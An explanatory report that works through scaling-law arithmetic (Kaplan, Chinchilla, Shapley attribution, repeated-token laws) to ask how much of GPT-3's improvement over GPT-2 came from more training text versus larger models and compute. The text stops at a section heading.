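# How much of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from more training text, and how much from compute and model size?

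## What grew between GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3?

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models that the company OpenAI introduced in 2018, 2019 and 2020. They use the same basic design, a kind of neural network called a transformer, and learned by predicting what comes next in a large collection of writing. Each new model was much larger than the one before and learned from more text.

The models also improved quickly. CoQA tests questions about a short passage and is scored from 0 to 100, with people reaching about 89. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) reported a score of 55 for GPT-2. The next year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported 81.5 for GPT-3, with no worked examples to imitate. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that both models had to answer from memory after seeing some sample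 answers, the share of correct answers rose from 4.1 percent to 29.9 percent. But OpenAI increased the model size, training text and compute together, so the scores alone cannot show which of these caused the improvement.

### What a language model learns to do

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model is trained only to make these predictions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2's objective as predicting the next word, given all the previous words in some text.

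The loss measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text. Lower is better. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a penalty of about 10.8 nats every time. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely options.

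GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.76 per word on the Penn Treebank, and GPT-3 had 20.5. The Penn Treebank is a collection of text that predates the modern internet, so it was unlikely to appear in web training data. In nats per word, the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02. The jump in test scores above came with this drop of only a little over half a nat.

Training changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, whose count is the model's size. The training program feeds in a batch of text, calculates how each parameter would have to change to lower the loss, shifts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. The number of tokens seen is the total text processed, including repeats, while the number of unique tokens is the amount of different text in the collection. One full pass through the collection is an epoch. A long training run on a small collection may repeat every page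 many times, so the number of tokens seen can be much larger than the number of unique tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for it. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2 operations. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, another 4. So a model with N parameters that sees D tokens needs roughly

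C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years for that. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another across the text, but for a model of GPT-3's shape this adds less than 2 percent.

In the formula above, D has to mean the number of tokens seen in training, because a repeated token takes as many operations as a new one, whatever the model learns from it. Kaplan and colleagues instead use D for the size of the dataset, and calculate training compute from the number of tokens seen, which is the batch size times the number of steps. Dataset size and tokens seen are equal only when the model goes through its text exactly once.

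The formula also shows that, with the training method held fixed, OpenAI could use more compute only by making the model larger or by training it on more tokens, whether new or repeated.

### The inputs side by side

| Model | Parameters | Training corpus | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | BooksCorpus, a collection of unpublished books | under a tenth of GPT-2's, by OpenAI's comparison | – | – |
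| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | WebText, 40 GB of web pages | about 9 billion (estimate; no official count) | never published | never published |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia | 499 billion in the corpus, about 240 billion of them seen | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |

The table includes GPT-1 as the starting point. Its row rests mostly on OpenAI's statement, when it announced GPT-2, that the new model had more than ten times the parameters of GPT-1 and was trained on more than ten times the data. The gaps in the GPT-2 row matter more. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the dataset and the training code, citing the risk of misuse, and Radford and colleagues gave the size of WebText in gigabytes and documents (slightly over 8 million) but not in tokens.

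WebText's token count can be estimated from WebText2, an enlarged version of the same collection that Kaplan and colleagues used for training. They reported that WebText2 was 96 GB and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. At that rate, WebText's 40 GB would hold about 9.5 billion tokens. OpenWebText, an open reproduction of WebText by outside researchers, has about 9 billion tokens, which is close enough to the estimate for this report's purposes.

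Radford and colleagues reported training GPT-2 on batches of 512 sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long, but did not say how many steps they trained it for. The best available hint is how Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-2, trained their own models. They used batches of the same size and by default trained for 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens. If GPT-2 was trained for that long, it went through WebText about 14 times and took around 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3 used some 260 times as much compute. If GPT-2 went through WebText only once, GPT-3 used about 3,600 times as much. Any ratio of GPT-3's compute to GPT-2's therefore depends on an assumed run length.

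The same uncertainty affects the text. GPT-3's corpus held about 52 times as many tokens as WebText, but training did not cover all of it. Brown and colleagues listed how many times training passed over each part: 0.44 times for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that made up most of the collection, 0.43 times for the larger set of books, and between 1.9 and 3.4 times for the rest. GPT-3 therefore trained on about 240 billion different tokens, 25 times as many as WebText held. If GPT-2 did train on 131 billion tokens, counting repeats, then the equivalent total for GPT-3 was only 2.3 times as large. So it could be true both that GPT-3 had fifty times the data and that it trained on about twice as much text. Model size, by contrast, grew about 115 times by any count.

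The context, the longest stretch of text the model can take into account, also doubled at each step, from 512 tokens in GPT-1 to 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3. The batch grew from about half a million tokens in GPT-2 to 3.2 million in GPT-3. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues moved some internal components around and enlarged the vocabulary. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues left out some of the comparisons between distant tokens to save computation. They described their approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's, which seems fair for the architecture.

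The training text changed in kind as well as amount between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2's corpus, WebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, with Wikipedia and pages in other languages removed. For GPT-3, OpenAI put Wikipedia back, added books, allowed more text in other languages, and took most of the corpus from Common Crawl, which it filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not sample these sources in proportion to their size, accepting some repetition in exchange for better text. WebText2, an expanded version of WebText, made up about 4 percent of the corpus but 22 percent of the text used in training. Some of any gain from the new corpus may therefore have come from how the text was selected rather than how much there was.

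### Was GPT-2 short of text?

Radford and colleagues wrote that all the GPT-2 models "still underfit WebText", meaning that they had not yet learned all that the text could teach them. Perplexity on the 5 percent of WebText held out for testing was still improving with more training time. The models also did about equally well on the pages they had trained on and the held-out pages, and both results improved together as the models got larger. A model that has exhausted its training text keeps getting better at the pages it has seen, by memorising them, while its performance on new pages stalls or gets worse.

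So the amount of training text did not limit GPT-2, in the sense that OpenAI could have lowered the loss without collecting more text, by training longer or by building a larger model.

The remark does not rule out a benefit from more text. A model that has not finished learning from WebText might still do better after the same amount of training on a wider range of material, particularly on tests of subjects WebText seldom covers. The remark also can't be assumed to hold for GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on WebText alone for the same 300 billion tokens, the model would have gone through every page more than 30 times. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when either the model or the dataset grows and the other stays fixed, so a corpus large enough for GPT-2 could well have been too small for GPT-3.

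The world was plainly not short of text. Radford and colleagues had already called web archives such as Common Crawl a source of "nearly unlimited text", and Brown and colleagues put Common Crawl at nearly a trillion words, enough to train even their largest model without repeating anything. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) later estimated the effective stock of text on the indexed web at around 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, about 40,000 times the size of WebText and 800 times the size of the whole GPT-3 corpus. The stock in 2019 was presumably smaller, but not by anything like those factors.

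OpenAI lacked clean text. Radford and colleagues passed over Common Crawl because of "significant data quality issues" and used Reddit votes as a simple filter instead. By the next year, the company had a filter that made Common Crawl usable and a model large enough to require the extra text. The pages themselves were already available (GPT-3's portion dates from 2016 to 2019).

### Data overhang

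People call this situation a data overhang, meaning that a stock of usable text existed before the compute and methods to exploit it, so progress is fast once they arrive. The term comes from an older one, "hardware overhang". *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes the case where the computers needed to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone writes the software. Usage has since become looser. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, reports that researchers use several different definitions and recommends either avoiding the term or defining it every time.

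The philosopher Nick Bostrom came near the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists a "content overhang" among the things that could let a machine of roughly human ability surpass people quickly. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, this means that a smart AI might read the whole internet fast and become much better as a result. In both cases, people have already written the text, no machine has yet been able to use it, and the gain comes all at once when one can.

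But Bostrom's machine is already about as capable as a person when it starts on the library, and it gains knowledge there. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nowhere near that level, and they needed the text to acquire any ability with language at all. A participant in the reading group identified the weak point that same autumn, asking why a machine that could read so well would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. That is much closer to what happened. Bostrom's content overhang is therefore an earlier idea related to the data overhang. Both concern the same stock of text, but they differ on when and how a machine would use it.

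The short post *AI overhangs depend on whether algorithms compute and data* points out that an overhang makes sense only if the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the others. If compute could simply replace text, a large stock of unused web pages would be no reason to expect a jump. If the two are complements, those pages go unused until there is enough compute to train on them, and then both matter.

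GPT-3 certainly had more training text than GPT-2, but how much of the improvement came from that text remains an open question. If OpenAI had trained a model with GPT-3's size and compute on WebText alone, how much of the improvement over GPT-2 would have disappeared? And how much better would GPT-2 have been if OpenAI had trained it on GPT-3's text and changed nothing else?

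## Why is there no single correct share for data?

Researchers could measure the contribution of the extra text by taking it away from GPT-3 or by giving it to GPT-2. The two experiments would give the same result only if the text helped a small model as much as a large one. If it helps the large model more, the measured contribution will be larger in the GPT-3 experiment, and both results will be correct.

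### Compute is already inside the other two

Data and compute can't be given separate shares of the gain, because compute depends on the amount of data. Training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In round figures close to the real ones, the smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters and goes once through 10 billion tokens, while the larger has 175 billion parameters and goes once through 300 billion. The 117-fold growth in parameters multiplied by the 30-fold growth in tokens accounts for the entire 3,500-fold growth in compute.

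(One can divide the 3,500 itself. On a logarithmic scale, the tokens account for 42 percent of it. But that is a share of the cost of the larger run, and says nothing about how much better the model became.)

"Data versus compute" has no definite meaning until we say what stays constant. If we keep the compute of the small run but train on 300 billion tokens, the model has to shrink to 50 million parameters, less than half the size of GPT-1. If we keep the compute of the large run but have only 10 billion tokens of text, we could use the spare compute for a bigger model, with 5.25 trillion parameters, or keep the model at 175 billion parameters and go through the same text 30 times. All of these compare more text with less text at equal compute, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same answer.

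Only the version with repetition also keeps the model size fixed. It compares new text with repeated text, which is a sensible but narrower question than people usually mean when they ask about data and compute. The natural way to divide up the whole gain is between parameters and text.

### A worked example

Kaplan and colleagues proposed a formula that contains both. It predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters and a dataset of D tokens:

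L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

The constants are Nc = 8.8 × 10¹³, Dc = 5.4 × 10¹³, αN = 0.076 and αD = 0.095. The first term in the bracket measures the shortage of parameters and the second the shortage of text, and each shrinks as its input grows. D is the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens processed in training. The formula assumes that training continues until the loss on held-out text stops falling, so compute does not appear in it.

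For the small model, the bracket is 6,527 + 5,400 = 11,927, and raising that to the power 0.095 gives a loss of 2.44 nats. For the large one it is 145 + 180 = 325, which gives 1.73. The formula also covers the two mixed cases, in which only one of the inputs grows:

| | 10 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| 175 billion parameters | 2.27 | 1.73 |

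The loss falls by 0.71 nats in total, from 2.44 to 1.73. If we increase the text first, the loss drops to 2.31, so text accounts for 0.13 nats, or 18 percent of the fall, and the larger model accounts for the rest. If we increase the model size first, the loss drops to 2.27, and adding the text then lowers it to 1.73, so text accounts for 0.54 nats, or 76 percent. Both calculations use the same formula, starting point and end point, so the shares differ only because of the order in which we increase text and model size.

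The extra text lowers the loss by a different percentage depending on the size of the model. The bracket is raised to the power 0.095, so halving it lowers the loss by about 6 percent, whatever its starting value. The extra text always subtracts 5,220 from the bracket. For the small model, the 6,527 due to the lack of parameters remains, so the bracket shrinks by less than half. For the large model, 5,220 is nearly the whole bracket, so subtracting it shrinks the bracket 17-fold.

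More text alone improves the result by 0.13 nats here, and more parameters alone by 0.17. The remaining 0.41 nats, or 57 percent of the improvement, is an interaction, meaning a gain that appears only when both grow together. The share credited to text depends mostly on how we allocate this 57 percent.

These figures are illustrations, not measurements of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues trained nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters and used at most 23 billion tokens, so the example extends their formula more than a hundredfold in model size and about thirteenfold in text. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that GPT-2 was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. The choice of constants matters less. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted all four constants jointly, and those values give text a share of 17 percent if it is increased before model size and 72 percent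 if it is increased after. Replacing 300 billion with the 240 billion different tokens in GPT-3's training changes the original shares by less than one percentage point.

### Three meanings of "contribution"

The example gives three defensible figures for text, and three more for parameters:

| Meaning | More text | More parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 0.13 nats (18%) | 0.17 nats (24%) | 43% |
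| But-for contribution | 0.54 nats (76%) | 0.58 nats (82%) | 157% |
| Shapley value | 0.33 nats (47%) | 0.37 nats (53%) | 100% |

(The totals come from the unrounded shares.)

The effect alone is what an input achieves when everything else stays at its old level. For data, it is how much better GPT-2 would have been with GPT-3's text. This figure is useful to someone who has a small model, cannot afford a larger one and wants to know whether to collect more text. The gain may still require much more compute, because training a model of the same size on 30 times as many tokens takes 30 times as many operations.

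The but-for contribution of an input is how much of the gain would have vanished if that input had stayed at its old level while the others grew. For data, this means training GPT-3 on WebText, the GPT-2 training set. On this formula, about three quarters of the improvement would have disappeared, so a shortage of text could have held the field back. Keeping the parameter count at its old level would have removed even more. The two contributions add up to 157 percent because each includes the full interaction between data and parameters.

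Epidemiologists also face this problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures may sum to more than 100 percent. If a person fell ill only because they both smoked and breathed dust at work, removing either exposure would have prevented the illness, so the case counts toward both. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study of chronic cough in which smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of cases, and smoking and dust together for 51.2 percent. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10 percent. The epidemiologists Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging each exposure's share over every possible ordering, so that the shares add up to the combined figure.

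That average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join. Two inputs have only two orders, so text's share is the average of 0.13 and 0.54, which is 0.33 nats.

### Why not just use the Shapley value?

This is one way to divide the credit, and it is appealing because the shares add up to 100 percent and nobody has to pick an order. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it because, when the inputs of an old image classifier were replaced one at a time with those of a new one, the credit each input received depended on the order. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) then used it for language models.

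There is also a mathematical argument for the Shapley value. It is the only way of dividing the total that meets three conditions, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two members who always add the same amount must get the same share (symmetry). A member who never adds anything must get nothing. When two games are combined, the shares must combine in the same way.

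But these are conditions on a fair division. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in data, describes them as axioms that "capture the notion of fairness". Fairness is desirable when people who earned money together each have a claim on it, but it is much less clear what it would mean to treat text and parameters fairly.

With two inputs, the fairness rule splits the interaction evenly, so the Shapley value of text is its effect alone plus half of the interaction, or 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33 nats. Nothing about how language models are trained justifies an even split. The rule would give the same split however much the text had grown and whichever input was harder to obtain. No experiment could measure 0.33 nats as the effect of text, because adding the text would lower the small model's loss by 0.13 and the large model's by 0.54. The Shapley value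 averages these two effects, which is reasonable if somebody needs a single number for a table, but it doesn't identify an additional cause.

One can also drop the symmetry condition. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) argues that the standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining a model's predictions, and averages only over orders that put known causes before their effects. That does not help much here, because OpenAI chose both the size of the model and the amount of text. The share for data would still depend on which order one chose. Someone might put text first because the web pages already existed and get 18 percent, or put it last because they worried about running out of pages and get 76 percent.

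Data's share also depends on what one counts as an input. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has two features, A and B, to which they add an exact copy of B as a third. The copy adds no information, yet listing it changes A's share. They study how to explain individual predictions, but the same problem applies directly to data and compute.

Suppose we divide the same fall of 0.71 nats between text and compute instead of between text and parameters, with each model going through its text once. If we add text but keep the old compute, the model has to shrink to 50 million parameters, and Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 2.98, which is worse than where we started. If we add compute but keep the old text, the model grows to 5.25 trillion parameters and the loss is 2.26. The share for text is therefore minus 77 percent if we add it first and 75 percent if we add it last. Its Shapley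 value is minus 1 percent, compared with 47 percent when the other input was parameters. These figures extrapolate the formula a long way, so their exact values deserve little trust. But the two runs and the fairness rule are the same as before, and the share for text fell from about half to about zero only because we changed which other input we compared it with.

Erdil and Besiroglu divided progress between algorithms, compute and data, while Ho and colleagues divided it between parameters, data and how efficiently models use each. The two studies' data shares therefore estimate different quantities.

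### Is the interaction real?

All of this assumes that parameters and text interact, and the only evidence so far is a formula that has the interaction built in. Kaplan and colleagues chose a formula that would allow for changes in vocabulary, reduce to the right one-input law when the other input is unlimited, and behave in a particular smooth way as the dataset becomes very large. They described the support for the last requirement as significantly weaker than for the other two, and noted that similar formulas without it were possible. They did not derive the formula from a theory of learning, and relied mainly on its good fit to the data.

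The Chinchilla law, the formula most researchers have used since 2022, has no interaction between model size and text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as replacing Kaplan's composite power with a "strictly additive decomposition", with one term for parameters, one for text, and a constant. A given increase in text therefore lowers the loss by the same amount for any model. The effect alone, the but-for contribution and the Shapley value are then all equal, so under this law there is a single correct share for data.

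Even then, it would be a share only of the fall in loss. Suppose two inputs each take 0.35 nats off a loss of 2.44. In perplexity, the first step goes from 11.5 to 8.1 and the second from 8.1 to 5.7. The input counted first gets credit for 3.4 points and the other for 2.4, although each lowers the loss by the same amount.

So the dispute depends on whether the additive law is true. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, Meta, August 2026) tested this directly, using two large sets of training runs in which model size and text varied separately. One set, Farseer, had 404 combinations of model size and text, with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and between 1 billion and 512 billion tokens. The researchers' own set had 134 combinations, with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens (an appendix gives the number of runs as 125).

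The test does not depend on any particular scaling law. If the loss is the sum of one term in N and another in D, the benefit of an extra parameter cannot depend on how much text there is, so the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, is zero everywhere. Videau and colleagues estimated this derivative on the Farseer runs by fitting a small curved surface to the losses around each point. They found that it was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that an extra parameter lowers the loss more when there is more text.

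They then fitted a law that allows for this:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law, and smaller values of k mean that the two inputs depend on each other more. The corresponding exponent in Kaplan's law, αD, is 0.095. Videau and colleagues obtained values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main sets of runs.

Adding this one parameter improved the predictions considerably. For models larger than any used in the fitting, the average error fell from 1.48 to 0.47 percent on the Farseer runs and from 0.83 to 0.39 percent on Meta's. For larger amounts of text, it fell from 1.98 to 0.88 percent on Farseer and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent on Meta's runs. When both model size and amount of text were beyond the fitted range, the error fell sharply on Meta's runs (5.17 to 0.70 percent) but only slightly on Farseer (2.46 to 2.31 percent). The additive law did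 worst where models had far too much or far too little text for their size, as one would expect if it omitted an interaction between the two.

However, the interaction is considerably weaker than Kaplan's law implies. Videau and colleagues also measured how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of text, and how the benefit of extra text changes with the number of parameters. These first-order cross-effects were small, with exponents of about 0.13 and 0.07 respectively. Doubling the text makes an extra parameter worth only about 9 percent more. The effects are larger over a big jump. With 30 times the text, an extra parameter is worth 56 percent more, and with 117 times the parameters, an extra token is worth about 40 percent more. That is still much less than in the worked example above, where the extra text lowered the loss four times as much for the large model as for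 the small one.

Under the law that Videau and colleagues fitted to the Farseer runs, text accounts for about 58 percent of the fall in loss over the same step if it is added first, 75 percent if it is added last, and 67 percent as a Shapley value. The law fitted to Meta's own runs gives about 58, 85 and 72 percent. These calculations are also extrapolations, since 175 billion parameters is 27 times the largest model in the main Farseer grid, and the training text was different from OpenAI's. They suggest that the 18 percent Kaplan's law gives for text alone is the least reliable of its three figures. The but-for contribution, which is text's share when it is added last, depends less on the choice of formula.

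The evidence for the interaction is also mixed. The value of k was between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of models trained on computer code and on the measurements originally used for the Chinchilla law, and on the Chinchilla measurements the new law predicted about as well as the old one. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training recipe partly explain this, because badly chosen settings could mask an interaction. That is plausible, but it also means that a value of k from these models may not hold for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose recipes were different again. The additive law does seem to miss something even in its own data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that two statistical methods that assume no particular formula cut the average squared error on the 245 Chinchilla measurements by almost half, though this doesn't show that the law is missing an interaction.

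Looking harder at GPT-2 and the full-size GPT-3 probably wouldn't settle the matter, because model size and training text grew nearly in balance from one to the other. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times the text to avoid a penalty. By that rule, a 117-fold increase in parameters requires about 34 times the text, and in the worked example the text grew 30-fold. When two inputs rise together like this, many divisions of the credit fit the results equally well.

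Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that if every model in a study has the same number of tokens per parameter, and parameters and text have similar exponents, their terms in the scaling law merge into one. The fit can then determine their combined effect but not how much belongs to each. They also trained about 1,900 small models, of 5 to 77 million parameters, and compared laws fitted to a narrow range of tokens-per-parameter ratios with laws fitted to runs that varied parameters and text independently. The independent design predicted new results better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. It had no such advantage overall on published runs from other groups, although those runs already covered several ratios.

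On Wikipedia text, one design implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, and the other implied C^0.68. Kricheli and colleagues conclude that a claim of the form "model size contributes X% and data Y%" requires runs that vary both inputs separately. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fill only two cells of the four-cell table above, and dividing the credit requires at least one of the other two.

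## What do scaling laws assign to text, and do repeated tokens count?

Nobody has published a version of GPT-3 trained only on GPT-2's text, but a scaling law can predict how well it would have done. Most researchers would start with the Chinchilla law, named after a model DeepMind introduced in 2022. Under this law, text accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 if we count each of the roughly 10 billion tokens in WebText, GPT-2's training set, only once. It accounts for about 20 percent if we count a token every time GPT-2 processed it.

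### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and a longer training run. One of their three methods was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

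L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the third as D grows, at rates set by α and β.

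The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the five values that minimized the mismatch between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a measure that limits the influence of runs that fit badly.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and normally declines during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took their losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones. The learning rate was still high at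 that point, so the losses were worse than a run planned for the shorter length would have reached.

The law adds the two shortages, so it gives text the same share whichever input we increase first. Tests by Videau and colleagues suggest that this is only an approximation, but it lets us set aside the problem of order for now.

### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

With the published constants, the parameter term falls by 0.247 nats, from 0.308 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 0.061 for GPT-3's 175 billion.

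GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes its text term 0.251. For GPT-2, D could be either the number of tokens in WebText or the number processed in training, including repeats. WebText has 10 billion tokens, which gives GPT-2 a text term of 0.651. The term then falls by 0.400 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is 62 percent of the total fall of 0.647. The best guess for the number processed in training is still 131 billion, the length of Kaplan and colleagues' standard run. That gives GPT-2 a text term of 0.317, so the term falls by only 0.066, which is 21 percent of a total fall of 0.313.

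The published constants have known faults. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original runs from a chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and they give text a somewhat smaller share:

| Constants | B | β | Text's share if GPT-2's D is 10 billion | Text's share if GPT-2's D is 131 billion |
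|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 62% | 21% |
| The same, before rounding | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 59% | 19% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 57% | 16% |
| The same, with five outlying runs kept in | 12,530 | 0.452 | 54% | 13% |

(The shares are calculated from the constants. Neither paper discusses GPT-2.)

The choice of D changes text's share of the gain by about forty percentage points, while the choice of constants changes it by about eight. Counting only the 240 billion different tokens that GPT-3 saw, rather than all 300 billion, would lower the 62 percent estimate to 61 percent.

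Text's share in the right-hand column is low partly because OpenAI increased model size far more than the number of tokens seen. If GPT-2 did see 131 billion tokens, GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters but saw only 2.3 times as many tokens. That means tokens per parameter fell from 87 to 1.7. The best ratio under the refitted law is around 20, so GPT-2 was small for the length of its training, while GPT-3 was very large.

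According to the refitted law, OpenAI had more to gain from adding parameters after GPT-2, but more to gain from adding tokens after GPT-3. Doubling GPT-2's parameters would have lowered its loss by 0.066 nats, and doubling its tokens would have lowered it by 0.040. For GPT-3, doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by only 0.013 nats, and doubling the tokens by 0.030. So tokens can account for a small share of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 even though a shortage of them was GPT-3's main limitation.

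### Tokens seen and unique tokens

The formula's answer changes from 62 to 21 percent when we reinterpret one symbol, and the experiments behind it can't show which interpretation is right. Hoffmann and colleagues always had more text than they used, so in their runs training for longer also meant training on more text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the law assumes every training token is unique. Because the number of tokens seen always equaled the number of unique tokens, fitting the law to these runs can't show which of them lowers the loss.

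According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the text term exists because training takes only a finite number of steps and uses only a sample of all the text there could be. The number of steps depends on compute, and the size of the sample depends on how much text someone has collected. The term therefore combines the two things we are trying to tell apart.

GPT-2 would have gone through WebText about 13 times in a run of 131 billion tokens. Setting D to 131 billion counts every repeat reading of a page as a new page. GPT-2 then appears to have had almost half as much text as GPT-3, which leaves little for extra text to explain. The resulting 21 percent is a share for longer training, which is one way of using compute, and not an estimate of what the new web pages contributed.

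Setting D to 10 billion has the opposite fault. It treats every pass after the first as worthless, as if OpenAI had stopped training GPT-2 after one pass. The predicted loss for GPT-2 rises from 2.32 to 2.65, and we credit GPT-3's new text with removing all of that increase. But Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 was still improving on held-out pages with more training. If GPT-2 went through WebText 13 times, some of the improvement we credited to GPT-3's new text had already come from those repeated passes.

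The length of GPT-2's training run is unpublished, and it might also have been shorter than 131 billion tokens. Using the refitted constants and counting every token seen, text's share of the gain falls from 57 percent if GPT-2 went through WebText once to 47 percent if twice, 36 percent if four times and 16 percent if 13 times.

(The worked example with Kaplan's formula avoided this difficulty only by leaving the length of training out altogether.)

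We need a formula that includes both numbers and gives a repeated token a value between zero and that of a new token.

### A law for repeated text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) produced a scaling law that accounts for repeated tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes through the same text. The models used GPT-2's architecture and tokenizer, and were trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

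They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. If the fraction is δ, the first repeat is worth 1 − δ of a new token, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding these up, and replacing the powers with an exponential that is nearly the same when δ is small, gives the number of new tokens that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

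U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant R\* sets how fast the value of repeats decays. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at 15.4, which means each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. The first few repeats are therefore nearly as good as new text, but by about the fifteenth, a repeated token is worth a little over a third of a new one.

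D′ cannot exceed U × (1 + R\*), or about 16 times the unique text, no matter how long training runs. For WebText, this limit is 164 billion tokens. Training on WebText for 13 passes is equivalent to training on about 94 billion new tokens, and 30 passes to about 141 billion.

The law also reduces the value of parameters when a model is too large for its text. Muennighoff and colleagues justified this with an extreme case. A model with 10 billion parameters can't learn more from a single token than a model with 1 billion can, yet the Chinchilla law predicts that the larger model will lower the loss by the same amount whether the dataset contains one token or a billion.

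So they calculated the best model size for one pass through the unique text, about 0.051 parameters per token, and treated any parameters beyond that as surplus. The surplus loses value according to the same formula, with the surplus size in place of the repeats and a smaller constant of 5.3. For WebText, the best size is 510 million parameters, and no model trained on it can count for more than about 3.2 billion.

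The effective parameters N′ and effective tokens D′ then go into a Chinchilla-style formula with constants for C4:

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

When there are no repeats and no surplus parameters, this is an ordinary Chinchilla law again.

### The four cases

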